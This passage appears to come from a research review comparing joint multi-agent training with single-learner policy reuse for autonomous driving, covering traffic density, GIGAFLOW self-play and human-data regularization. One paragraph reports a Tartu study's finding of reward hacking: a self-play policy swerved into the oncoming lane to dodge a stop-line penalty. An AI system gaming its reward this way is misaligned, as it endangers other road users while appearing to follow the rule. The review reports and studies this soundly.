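| Study | Same reward | Same number of cars in training | Same traffic in testing | Tested copies | Training runs per policy |
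|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schutera and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No repeats reported |
| Gujgiczer and Szabó | No | No | Yes | Yes | No repeats reported |
| Gujgiczer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No repeats reported |
| Yan and Liu | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Five |
| Samak and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No repeats reported |

A fair test would keep the road, number of cars, reward and observations the same, and change only how many cars learn. It would also tune each strategy separately with equal effort, because settings that suit a single learner may work poorly for a group. Schutera and colleagues suspected that this was true of their own settings.

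Equal training is harder to define, because four learners that share a network collect four hours of experience in each hour of simulated driving, while a single learner collects one. Matching simulated time therefore gives the joint policy four times as much data, and matching total experience gives it only a quarter of the simulated time. Reporting both comparisons would be best, because if joint training performs better only when it has more data, a developer could get the same benefit by training the single car for longer.

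Each policy should then drive among the scripted cars, among its own copies, and among drivers that neither policy trained with. Otherwise the choice of test traffic can determine which policy scores better, since a policy usually does best in the conditions it trained for. The scores should include collisions and arrivals per car as well as per episode. Per-car rates keep a policy from looking worse just because there are more cars, and arrivals show when cars avoid collisions only by staying still.

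To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 12% and 17%, a researcher would need about 770 independent episodes per policy, not 100. More episodes can't make up for a lucky or unlucky training run, so the researcher also has to train each policy several times from different starting weights and check whether the difference between the strategies is larger than the differences between runs of the same strategy.

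It would also help to know why joint training works when it does. Cars that train together meet drivers that resemble themselves, and those drivers keep changing. To separate these two effects, a researcher could install the finished joint policy in all the other cars, freeze it, and train one new car among them. If copies of the new car's policy then drove together as well as the jointly trained cars, the benefit would come from training among similar drivers, and the other cars wouldn't need to learn at the same time.

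## How traffic density and the share of learned cars change the result

None of the direct comparisons shows whether the choice of training strategy matters more on a crowded road. Schutera et al. and Gujgiczer et al. both raised the share of learned cars, but always with 20 cars on the road. Other researchers have varied the density, and a few have also varied the share, but almost all of them tested only one strategy.

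### Copies of one taxi in a crowded city

The taxi study by O'Keeffe and colleagues bears most directly on policy reuse, because it puts a policy calculated for one taxi into more and more vehicles. If a passenger appears at intersection $i$ with probability $p_i$ in each time step, a lone taxi's expected search time from there is

$$x_i = 1 + (1 - p_i)\,\min_{j} x_j$$

where $j$ runs over the neighboring intersections. The taxi spends one step at $i$, and if it finds nobody, it drives on to the neighbor with the shortest expected search. Nothing in the formula depends on where other taxis are.

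Suppose passengers appear in 30% of time steps at a busy intersection and in 10% at a quiet one nearby. A lone taxi should go to the busy one. If three taxis with the same policy are already there and each taxi has an equal chance of getting the fare, a fourth finds a passenger in only 7.5% of time steps. It would do better at the quiet intersection, but the shared policy still sends it to the busy one.

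Taxis that use copies of the same policy can also get stuck together. The policy always picks the same next street from a given intersection, so two empty taxis that arrive at the same moment follow the same route until one finds a passenger. Taxis that turn at random soon separate. This may be why random driving beat the copies on the crowded artificial grid, which had only 25 intersections.

| Street network | Copies at high density | Where one new learner found its advantage |
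|---|---|---|
| Artificial grid | Idle for longer than random taxis | Less promising intersections that the copies neglected |
| Manhattan | Long idle times, like every other kind of taxi | The same |
| San Francisco | Long idle times, like every other kind of taxi | The same |
| Singapore | Idle for less time than the alternatives | A few popular intersections |

Each density result comes from one simulated day, so small differences between the kinds of taxi could be chance. Copying the new learner's successful policy to all the taxis wouldn't be an easy fix for a fleet operator, because the neglected intersections would then fill up too.

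In these tests, the density rose while the share of copies stayed at 100%. O'Keeffe and colleagues also ran a population with equal numbers of copies, random taxis and "greedy" taxis, which head for the neighboring intersection with the most passengers. But they averaged the idle times over all three kinds, so the result doesn't show how the copies performed when they made up a smaller share of the taxis. They left joint training for future work.

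Looking for passengers is also quite different from driving in a lane. The simulated taxis move at a constant speed however many share a street, and they can't collide, so a copy does harm only by taking a fare that another taxi could have taken. On a highway, copies can also slow each other down or crash. The study therefore shows what happens when many vehicles choose the same place. The nearest equivalent on a highway is several cars heading for the same gap.

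### Why inflow isn't density

Many highway studies set the inflow, the number of vehicles per hour that try to enter the road. The density then depends on how fast the traffic moves, because density equals flow divided by speed.

In the merge simulated by Cui and colleagues, a learned policy rewarded for outflow roughly halved traffic density at the same inflow setting. Density, estimated by dividing outflow by average speed, was about 59 vehicles per kilometer with human drivers alone and about 31 with the learned policy.

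Two policies tested at the same inflow may therefore be tested at different densities. Such a test can show which policy handles a given demand better, but it is a problem for comparing how well they cope with close traffic, because the better policy lowers the density and so makes the driving easier.

### Thirty policies for one merge

Zhang, Macke and colleagues (2021) varied the inflow of traffic and the share of automated cars separately. They simulated a single-lane highway with one on-ramp, where automated cars on the main road tried to reduce congestion. These automated cars shared one network and learned together with PPO.

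The researchers trained a policy for every combination of three main-road inflows (1,650, 1,850 and 2,000 vehicles per hour), five shares of learned cars (10%, 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%) and two ways of placing those cars in traffic (evenly and at random). They then evaluated all 30 policies at inflows from 1,600 to 2,000 and shares of up to 40%, using 100 random seeds. They measured outflow as well as average speed because learned cars can raise average speed without improving traffic.

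The most robust policy was trained at the highest inflow, with learned cars making up 30% of traffic and placed at random. Zhang and colleagues think heavy inflow helps because it produces both dense and sparse stretches of traffic. They suspect that learned cars are rarely close together in training when their share is low, and rarely far apart when it is high.

Placement determines whether learned cars ever directly follow each other. At a 30% share, even spacing always puts a human driver between two learned cars, while random placement puts about 30% of learned cars directly behind another one. Even so, policies trained with random placement also did better when the test traffic had even spacing, so a closer match between training and test traffic isn't always best.

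The selected policy significantly outperformed human traffic at every tested share of learned cars, from 1% upward. With a policy trained at 1,650 vehicles per hour, both speed and throughput fell as the inflow rose. However, Zhang and colleagues chose the selected policy by its results in these same test conditions, and they trained only one policy per combination, so its advantage may partly reflect a lucky training run.

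The tests on new roads don't have that selection problem. On a road with two ramps, the policy still improved on human traffic, but only slightly, and the gain shrank as the distance between the ramps was reduced from 800 to 200 meters. When the ramps are close, a jam at the second reaches back to the first, and cars approaching the first ramp can't observe its cause.

On a two-lane road, learned cars made up 10% to 40% of the right lane and none of the left. Outflow rose by about 4% and speed roughly doubled, which again implies that density fell by about half. This result was not guaranteed, because in earlier work a policy trained on a single-lane ring road had failed on a two-lane ring.

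Joint training can thus produce one policy that works across a range of inflows and shares. It is unclear whether single-agent training could do the same, because all 30 policies were trained jointly. A single-learner version would have been a small addition to the experiments. At a 10% share, only about two learned cars are on this 700-meter road at once.

### From a ring road to a highway

On a ring road, density is the number of cars divided by the length of the ring, so researchers can set it exactly. In *Dissipating stop-and-go waves in closed and open networks via deep reinforcement learning*, Kreidieh, Wu and Bayen studied whether policies from such closed roads work on open ones. They removed nearly all stop-and-go waves on a straight open road with 10% automated cars, and made the waves smaller and less frequent with only 2.5%.

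In *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic*, Kreidieh, Zhao and colleagues (2022) report that policies trained on a ring road do well in single-lane merges they have never encountered, provided the ring had a similar traffic density to the merge. According to Cui and colleagues, however, the transferred policy did not outperform one trained on the merge from the start.

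Cui and colleagues also transferred their central policy from the small merge to a simulated stretch of Interstate 696 in Michigan. It controlled cars only in a window around the junction, where the road resembled the one it had trained on. Outflow was 1,017 vehicles an hour, compared with 1,013 for a policy trained from scratch in that window and 937 for human drivers. The difference between the two learned policies is well within chance. Outflow was only 367 with a policy trained on the whole highway, which controlled up to 30 cars. Keeping local conditions similar to those in training seems to have mattered more than training on the full road.

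These transfers move one policy to a new road rather than copying it from one car into a fleet. The 2022 experiment by Kreidieh and colleagues comes closer to copying a policy across a fleet. They trained policies on rings with one to four learning cars, then installed each policy in 5% of the vehicles on a simulated mile of Interstate 210 in Los Angeles. The version with one learning car is policy reuse, and the others are joint training with a shared network.

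The ring grew by 250 to 360 meters for each learning car, so the density stayed in the same range. At the target traffic speeds, that gives roughly 20 vehicles per learning car, close to the 5% share on the highway. Adding a second learning car accounted for much of the reduction in the time vehicles spent stopped, while adding a third and a fourth helped little.

Either joint training or the longer ring could explain this result. On a short ring, the disturbance from a learning car's braking spreads to the cars behind it and soon travels round to the cars in front, which doesn't happen on a real highway. A policy trained on a short ring may therefore rely on an effect that is absent on the open road. The policies with several learners also started from the single-learner policy and trained for longer. To separate these causes, a researcher could train one learner on the double-length ring,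 with a scripted car in place of the second learner.

Policies trained without lane changes kept too little distance and let waves form on Interstate 210. Adding random cut-ins to the ring largely fixed this, but when cut-ins happened at four times the real rate, the cars left needlessly large gaps, which reduced speed and throughput. These runs tested only one highway density and one share of learned cars.

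### Crashes as traffic gets denser

In *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021) trained cars jointly at three traffic levels. The easy level had 2 to 6 vehicles, the medium 4 to 8 and the hard 7 to 11. About half the vehicles were learned cars at every level, so from easy to hard the density more than doubled and the number of learned cars rose from about two to about five, while their share hardly changed.

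The table shows collision rates in testing. Model predictive control is a conventional method that plans ahead using a model of how vehicles move. The other methods are learned, and all the learned cars share one network. Chen and colleagues use the name MAPPO for PPO with a shared network and a reward averaged over all the cars.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' policy | 0% | 7% | 16% |
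| The same, with a safety supervisor | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MAPPO | 0% | 2% | 34% |
| MAACKTR | 8% | 12% | 18% |
| MAA2C | 2% | 8% | 52% |
| Model predictive control | 3% | 3% | 40% |

Some of the increase in the crash rate comes from having more cars that can crash. If each of MAPPO's cars had kept its medium-level risk, the crash rate at the hard level would have been about 3%, but it was 34%. For Chen and colleagues' own policy without the supervisor, the same calculation gives 11%. The actual rate was 16%, and with about 90 test episodes, the difference could be due to chance.

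The reward may explain part of this difference. Chen and colleagues train their policy by rewarding each car with the average for itself and its neighbors. When they used the average over all the cars instead, the policy still did reasonably well at the two lighter traffic levels but failed at the hard level, which they attribute to credit assignment. However, the number of learned cars and the density rose together, so the experiment can't show which caused the failure.

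The supervisor's perfect score is weak evidence about training, because the supervisor overrides unsafe actions. It ranks the learned cars, generally putting those on the ramp first, and predicts the next eight steps (1.6 seconds) for each in turn. If a car's chosen action would lead to a collision, the supervisor replaces it with the one that leaves the most room. It then plans the lower-ranked cars around that choice.

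This settles who goes first, which identical policies struggle to do. It might work just as well for copies of a policy trained alone, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that. The supervisor predicts the human drivers with the same IDM and MOBIL models that control them in the simulation, apart from some added noise, so real drivers would be harder to predict. Even in simulation, no collisions in 90 episodes is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3% per episode.

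In *Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Non-signalized Intersections*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a modified QMIX to control eight cars at an intersection without traffic lights. They trained it at an inflow of 150 vehicles per hour per lane, then retrained it at 300.

| Inflow per lane | Average speed | Fuel use | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 vehicles/hour | 13.52 m/s | 2.06 ml/s | 0 |
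| 300 vehicles/hour | 12.61 m/s | 1.82 ml/s | 4 |

Fuel use fell by 12% per second but by about 5% per meter driven, because the cars were also slower. The collisions matter more because they happened even after the researchers had retrained the policy for the heavier traffic and kept the version with the fewest crashes.

Those collisions are less surprising because each car's network received only its own position and speed, and nothing about the human-driven cars around it. A separate rule slowed the car when it got very close to another vehicle. The number of controlled cars stayed at eight, so heavier traffic could lower the share of learned cars as well as raise the density.

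At the lower inflow, Guo and colleagues compared QMIX with PPO, which they call a single-agent method. PPO averaged 10.48 meters per second with four collisions. The comparison doesn't show that density favors joint training, because they didn't repeat it at 300 vehicles per hour and because PPO differs from QMIX in much more than how many cars learn.

Dense traffic is also hard for a single learner. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) reports that a car trained directly in dense traffic learned to stay still in the merge lane. Random attempts to merge mostly fail in such traffic, so the car seldom learns that some drivers will let it in. The remedy was to start training with 5 to 12 cars on the main lane and then raise the density. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) also put one learning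 car among IDM drivers, at low, medium and high densities. Neither study put copies of a learned policy in several cars, so a drop in performance at high density isn't by itself evidence against policy reuse or joint training.

### Raising the share at a bottleneck

Yan, König and Burgard (2024), in *Agent-Agnostic Centralized Training for Decentralized Multi-Agent Cooperative Driving*, varied both the traffic inflow and the share of automated cars. A single PPO learner trains one policy for all the automated cars near a bottleneck, using experience from all of them rather than from one car among scripted ones. This is joint training with parameter sharing, although they call it single-agent reinforcement learning.

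Many joint training algorithms need a fixed set of agents, but cars constantly enter and leave a road. Yan and colleagues handle this with an attention network, which learns how much weight to give each vehicle and can process any number of them up to a set maximum. They describe each vehicle with eight numbers, including its position, speed and turn signal. A mask hides vehicles outside a car's sensor range, so each car acts only on what it could detect, but the critic sees every vehicle during training.

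The researchers trained a separate policy for each combination of road and share of learned cars, with five random seeds. The table shows throughput for cars with a sensor range of 100 meters. Throughput is the flow of vehicles out of the road as a percentage of the flow in.

| Road | Inflow per hour | No learned cars | 5% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way intersection | 1,000 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
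| Three-way intersection | 2,500 | 53.6 | 61.9 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Four-way intersection | 2,500 | 54.0 | 57.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 | 58.8 |
| On-ramp | 4,500 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| Lane drop | 1,500 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| Lane drop | 3,000 | 51.9 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 67.6 | 67.0 |

In light traffic, learned cars bring almost no gain at any share. In heavy traffic, the first 5% of learned cars bring more than half of the total gain at both intersections and the lane drop. Raising the share from 40% to 80% adds little and sometimes reduces the gain by a fraction of a point.

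The loss is larger when the cars can see only 50 meters. At the lane drop with 2,000 vehicles an hour, throughput falls from 93.2% with 5% learned cars to 82.0% with 80%, which is still above the 78.1% with no learned cars. Yan and colleagues suspect that training gets harder because there are so many combinations of actions, about 2.8 trillion for 16 active cars with six actions each.

A driving style that does little harm in a few cars can block a road when most cars have it. In a further test, Yan and colleagues made the automated cars brake and accelerate more gently and accept fewer small gaps. With no learned policy and a 5% share, these cars began to queue on the ramp, but human drivers got past them by forcing their way in. At 80%, the queue blocked the whole merging lane, and only about 30% of the ramp traffic got through.

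Joint training roughly tripled the ramp's throughput at that share. Automated cars on the freeway lost a little time opening gaps that the cautious cars on the ramp could use. This doesn't test policy reuse, because the cautious driver followed a script rather than a learned merging policy. But policy reuse could produce the same jam if a car learned to wait for human drivers to open a gap and copies of its policy then replaced most of those drivers.

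### The missing experiment

| Study | What varied | Strategy | Counted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keeffe and colleagues | Density | Policy reuse | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Inflow, share and placement | Joint training | No |
| Kreidieh and colleagues (Interstate 210) | Number of learners and ring length | Both | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Density and number of learned cars | Joint training | Yes |
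| Guo and colleagues | Inflow | Joint training | Yes |
| Yan and colleagues | Inflow and share | Joint training | No |

None of these studies trained cars both ways and then varied traffic density and the share of learned cars independently. The two that varied the share over a wide range used a simulator that prevents collisions, so they measured only how well traffic flowed. Policy reuse might do well on traffic flow and still be dangerous.

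The missing experiment would compare the training strategies at every combination of traffic density and share of learned cars. A researcher could test densities of 15, 30 and 45 vehicles per kilometer per lane, each with one learned car and with shares of 10%, 30%, 60% and 100%. The simulator would have to allow crashes, and to keep the density from drifting it would have to hold the number of vehicles constant, as DeepTraffic does, instead of setting an inflow.

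Single-agent training needs one policy per density because only one car learns. Joint training needs one for each combination of density and the four higher shares. The total is 15 policies, and training each with five seeds takes 75 runs. Zhang and colleagues needed seven hours per policy on a 12-core processor. At that rate, all the runs would take about three weeks on one machine.

The grid could also help explain why copies do worse, if they do. It may be that only the chance of meeting another copy matters. That chance is 47% when copies make up 10% of cars and six neighbors affect a maneuver, and also when copies make up 27% and two neighbors affect it. If copies crash equally often in both cases, the encounters between them are probably the main problem. If they crash more often with six neighbors, density itself raises the crash rate, and it may do so just as much for jointly trained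 cars.

Testing every policy in all 15 traffic conditions would show how quickly each one fails outside the condition it was trained in. It would also be worth training both strategies on a random mix of densities, which the self-play simulator GIGAFLOW creates by randomizing the number of cars. A single learner can also train on this mix, so any benefit from varied traffic shouldn't count as a benefit of joint training.

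## Training one network by letting it drive every car

The joint-training experiments described so far had at most a few dozen learning cars. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) worked on a far larger scale, training one policy over 1.6 billion kilometers of driving in Apple's GIGAFLOW simulator. Copies of that policy always controlled every moving road user, including cyclists and pedestrians.

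### How the training works

GIGAFLOW runs 38,400 worlds in parallel on eight graphics processors. Each world uses a stretched, skewed or mirrored version of one of eight road maps and starts with a random number of agents, from 1 to 150. The simulator gives each agent a random size, starting position and destination, with up to three waypoints.

Every 0.3 seconds, each agent observes its own motion, the nearby road layout and traffic lights, and the positions, sizes and velocities of up to 20 other agents within 200 meters. The shared policy network then picks one of 12 actions, each of which changes the forward and sideways acceleration. The policy and the critic have nearly identical designs, with about three million parameters each. Training uses PPO with parameter sharing, and each agent gets its own reward.

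An agent earns one point for each waypoint it reaches. It loses points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, rough driving and poor lane position. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws random weights for most of these terms, separately for each agent. For example, a collision at $v$ meters per second subtracts $\alpha + 0.1v$ points, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 3. At 10 meters per second, the most reckless driver ($\alpha = 0$) loses 1 point, as much as it earns at a waypoint, while the most careful ($\alpha = 3$) loses 4.

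Each agent's reward weights are part of its input, so one network learns a range of driving styles. A developer can later pick a style by setting the weights, without retraining. The agents can't see each other's weights.

Most driving is uneventful, and the critic soon learns to predict it well. GIGAFLOW therefore discards the steps whose outcomes were very close to the critic's predictions, which removes about 80% of the data. This raised the training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second. A full run covers a trillion steps, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. It costs less than $8,000, based on the reported cost of less than $5 per million kilometers.

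Some skills appeared only after a huge amount of training. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes into one, and all the cars ran the same policy. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, cars in the farthest lane sometimes merged. After 100 billion, all the cars got through in each of 100 runs.

### Varied drivers and varied density

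Because the weights are random, each agent practices among cautious and reckless drivers, so it can't learn to assume that other cars will yield. The simulator also causes up to 5% of agents to be occasionally blind to other vehicles and up to 10% to brake sharply for no reason.

Random weights change how cars behave. Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu, who used a similar scheme, looked at pairs of cars in which both drivers had a collision weight below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. These pairs made up 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions.

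But the variety is limited because all the drivers run one network. They can share a habit that none of the weights affects, such as which car goes first when two reach a junction at the same time.

GIGAFLOW varies the traffic density by randomizing the number of agents. Its maps have between 4 and 40 kilometers of lanes, so the average density ranges from one agent per 40 kilometers of lane to about 38 per kilometer. A policy trained this way is trained on empty roads and in jams, but it never controls the only learned car among other kinds of drivers, as it would in the first self-driving car in a city.

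### How well the policy drives

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three benchmarks without further training. CARLA has long routes with staged hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes that start from recorded traffic. The best earlier drivers had each been trained or designed by hand for one benchmark.

| Benchmark | Best earlier score | GIGAFLOW policy |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three route sets | 88.3 | 94.7 |
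| nuPlan | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | 94.3 | 99.2 |

The policy's lead on nuPlan is small, and it had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also devised the Waymax score themselves, but the policy's collision rate, which is used to calculate that score, was 0.43%, compared with 4.6% for the best earlier policy.

In all three benchmarks, the surrounding vehicles followed fixed rules, which in nuPlan and Waymax were versions of the IDM. The policy had never driven among such cars, so its results show that it learned more than how to drive among copies of itself. How well it would drive among people who react to it remains untested in these benchmarks.

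In a separate test, each simulated world held 50 copies of the policy, all set to drive carefully. On average, a car drove 3 million kilometers, or 17.5 years without a break, between incidents in which it collided or left the road. Copies of one policy can therefore share a road safely in simulation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometers, but human drivers also encounter careless drivers and people who drive differently from them. The test also removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion and let the cars make 15 decisions per second instead of about three.

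### Would a single learner have done as well?

The GIGAFLOW results show that self-play works, but they don't show that it beats single-agent training with the same amount of compute, because the earlier drivers in the table differed from the GIGAFLOW policy in data, design and compute as well as in how many cars learned.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran shorter experiments that each left out one part of the training setup, such as the random rewards, the disturbances to the cars' motion or the filtering of uninformative steps. Without the filtering, the policy's CARLA score leveled off much lower. None of these experiments changed the number of agents or replaced the copies of the policy with scripted drivers. The team also had a single-agent version of the simulator that could train a policy in under 20 minutes, but they used it to find bugs and report no benchmark scores for it.

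Self-play's clearest advantage here is the amount of experience it produces. A GIGAFLOW world starts with about 75 agents on average, and nearly all of them supply training data. If only one of them learned, a trillion steps of experience would take about 75 times as long to collect, or roughly two years instead of ten days. That is an upper estimate, because scripted cars need less computing power than cars driven by a neural network. A single learner might also need fewer steps, since the other drivers wouldn't keep changing. *DriveZero* (2026), which trained policies both ways in one simulator, found no consistent advantage for self-play.

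### A smaller version in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues followed the GIGAFLOW approach, hoping to eventually run a policy on a real car in Tartu. They trained on a detailed map of the city, with 32 agents at a time in a square 200 meters across. Their networks had about 600,000 parameters, and each took 8 to 10 days to train on one graphics processor.

They tried two network designs. The Deep Sets network, which is similar to GIGAFLOW's, compresses the surrounding objects into a short summary. It trained on 630 years of driving. The Transformer, which can relate each object to all the others, is slower to train and trained on only 57 years, or 0.6% of GIGAFLOW's total.

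| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA testing routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

Both networks fell far short of GIGAFLOW on CARLA's long routes, but on Waymax's eight-second scenes the Transformer beat the best score from before GIGAFLOW. Self-play can therefore produce decent driving over short distances with fewer than a trillion steps.

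Many of the CARLA failures involved traffic rules. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations by the Transformer and estimate that about 84% came from different definitions of a violation. CARLA penalizes a car that is still entering the junction when the light turns red, while their training penalized only crossing the stop line on red. The other 16% were reward hacking. The stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car swerved around it into the oncoming lane and avoided the penalty.

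The researchers also chose not to penalize cars for driving through stop signs, because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish them from yield signs. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they reviewed, the car had nobody to yield to. In 24% it did yield, but stopped in the wrong place. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

The study differed from GIGAFLOW in its map, network size, amount of experience and rewards, so it can't show which difference mattered most. It does show that a policy trained by self-play learns a traffic rule only if the reward covers it or if breaking it causes trouble with other cars.

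### When the other drivers aren't copies

Sisask and colleagues also staged 63 encounters between two copies of the Transformer policy, one on a main road and one on a side road with a yield line. The cars would have collided if neither had braked or steered. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. When the researchers hid the yield line from both cars, the outcome changed in only one encounter.

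The copies had therefore learned a rule for who goes first, but a different one from the rule people use. A human driver on the main road expects the car on the side road to wait.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) introduces BehaviorBench, a benchmark built to look for such problems. It places one test car in each of 1,000 difficult recorded scenes and varies what controls the other vehicles. A drive scores zero if the car misses its goal, leaves the road or causes a collision, and otherwise earns up to 100 points for comfort and lane keeping.

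The table compares a self-play policy trained with a fixed reward, a self-play policy trained with random reward weights, and PDM, a rule-based planner. The scores for the random-weight policy come from *CounterPlay*, which used the same benchmark. SMART is a model trained to imitate recorded human driving.

| Who drives the other cars | Self-play, fixed reward | Self-play, random weights | PDM |
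|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-reward self-play policy | 59.5 | 66.8 | 29.2 |
| SMART | 47.2 | 59.0 | 30.4 |
| IDM | 45.1 | 49.0 | 24.1 |
| Replayed human drivers | 37.1 | 55.7 | 20.7 |

The fixed-reward policy did best among cars that drove the way it did. Over 100 billion training steps, it caused almost no collisions in self-play traffic, but its collision rate among IDM cars stayed about ten times as high and didn't steadily improve. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to the drivers they train with.

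Part of the gap may exist because self-play traffic is easier to drive in. PDM, which never trained with other cars, also scored higher in self-play traffic than among IDM cars, but it gained only 5 points, while the fixed-reward policy gained 14.

Random weights seem to help, especially among replayed human drivers, where the score rose from 37 to 56. But that policy's training reward also covered comfort and lane keeping, which the benchmark counts, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the varied partners.

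The random-weight policy's main remaining fault was hesitation. It ran out of time in 23% of its drives and caused a collision in fewer than 4%. Another billion steps of self-play raised its average score across eight kinds of traffic only from 58.5 to 58.7, though that is only 1% of its original training.

With the same budget, *CounterPlay* goes back to a moment before a failure and has the car try again in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. If a retry succeeds without causing another vehicle a new or earlier crash, and succeeds again in a repeat run, the network learns to imitate it. This method raised the average score to 66.6 and lowered the rate of at-fault collisions from 3.8% to 2.6%. Simply switching the original policy to its aggressive style raised the score more, to 69.9, but also raised the collision rate to 4.4%.

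### Adding human driving data

Another response is to keep self-play but penalize the policy for straying too far from how people drive. Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky did this in 2024 with human-regularized PPO. A network first learns to imitate recorded drivers and then stays fixed while a second network trains by self-play. The second network minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_o\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\big]$$

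where $\tau$ is the imitation policy, $\pi$ the self-play policy and $o$ what the car observes. This is the form that Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, give for their later version of the method. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If people brake in a certain situation 80% of the time and the policy brakes 20% of the time, the divergence is 0.83. If the policy brakes 70% of the time, it is only 0.03. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much human-likeness counts against the driving reward.

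The 2024 work was small. Cornelisse and colleagues report that its simulator ran at 2,000 steps per second, so 140 million steps on 200 recorded scenes took five days. Wang and colleagues note that a larger self-play project by Cornelisse and others a year later used thousands of scenes, and that its cars reached more than 99% of their goals.

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger reference, a large model already trained to predict how all the vehicles in a scene will move. Training gives the self-play policy a higher reward for actions that are likely under this model, and adds a KL term like the one above. The reference model takes the whole scene as input and scores each car's action at each step. This also makes credit assignment easier, because an odd action gets a lower reward at the step where it happens, without waiting for a crash.

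After a billion training steps, SPACeR scored 0.741 on a Waymo benchmark of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. Ordinary self-play scored 0.710, and a version that appears to be human-regularized PPO scored 0.716. The reference model scored 0.766, but SPACeR's much smaller network ran about nine times as fast. The benchmark measures only resemblance to human traffic, not how safely a policy drives among people.

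### How much human data does it take?

In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human driving data self-play needs. They trained their smaller imitation policies on 10 minutes to 3 hours of recordings, and the largest on 30 hours. They then trained each self-play policy for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The only rewards were +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

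The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes, first with copies of a policy driving every car and then with one learned car among cars that replayed recorded human driving. A collision counts as at-fault if the learned car was moving toward a vehicle in front of it. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human data used | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions among replayed humans | Left the road among replayed humans | Successful drives among replayed humans |
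|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Training on thirty minutes of human driving cut the policy's at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but its overall success rate barely changed because it left the road more often. The remaining at-fault collisions were also milder. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, the level above which serious injuries become much more likely, fell from 23% without human data to 2% with it.

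The imitation policy can help even if it drives poorly. On its own, a policy trained on 30 minutes of data completed only 37% of drives among replayed human drivers. The final policy got most of its skill from self-play, while the imitation policy made its driving style more human. Policies trained with human data kept larger gaps, cut in less and took an average of 64 steps to finish a drive, compared with 38 for pure self-play.

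Adding varied training scenes reduced collisions more than adding human data did. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, a pure self-play policy trained on 10 scenes had an at-fault collision rate of 46% among replayed humans. Training on 50,000 scenes lowered the rate to 4.9%, and adding 30 minutes of human data lowered it further to 2.6%.

*CounterPlay* trained its random-weight policy for a final billion steps with an adapted version of the method. In randomly chosen scenes, the policy then scored 69.9 on average, compared with 68.2 after the same amount of ordinary self-play. In the difficult scenes, both policies scored 58.7. Human data may help less when a policy has already trained with varied partners, or a billion steps may be too few to show the benefit.

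None of these studies tested a self-play policy among live human drivers. Replayed drivers don't react to the learned car, so tests that use them are too harsh when the car pulls out unexpectedly and too easy when it hesitates.

### Policy reuse in the same simulator

Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies with one learner driving among replayed human drivers, then reused each policy by letting copies of it drive all the cars. Much as the theory predicts, the at-fault collision rate rose, from 0.2–0.3% in the replayed traffic used for training to 0.8–1.2% among copies.

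Among the replayed drivers, these policies did better than every self-play policy in the table, including those trained with human data. Among copies, they did worse than the self-play policies trained with at least 30 minutes of human data, which collided in 0.2% of drives or fewer. But they weren't clearly worse than pure self-play, which had a 1.0% collision rate among copies, counting all collisions, not just at-fault ones. In this test, joint training alone didn't produce a large advantage over reuse.

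Cornelisse and colleagues think self-play makes policies more robust because the other drivers react and keep improving. Replayed drivers do neither, so comparing self-play with training among replayed drivers can't show which of the two matters. Training another policy alone, among scripted cars that react but don't learn, would help separate the two effects.

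## Matched tests of training one car against training many

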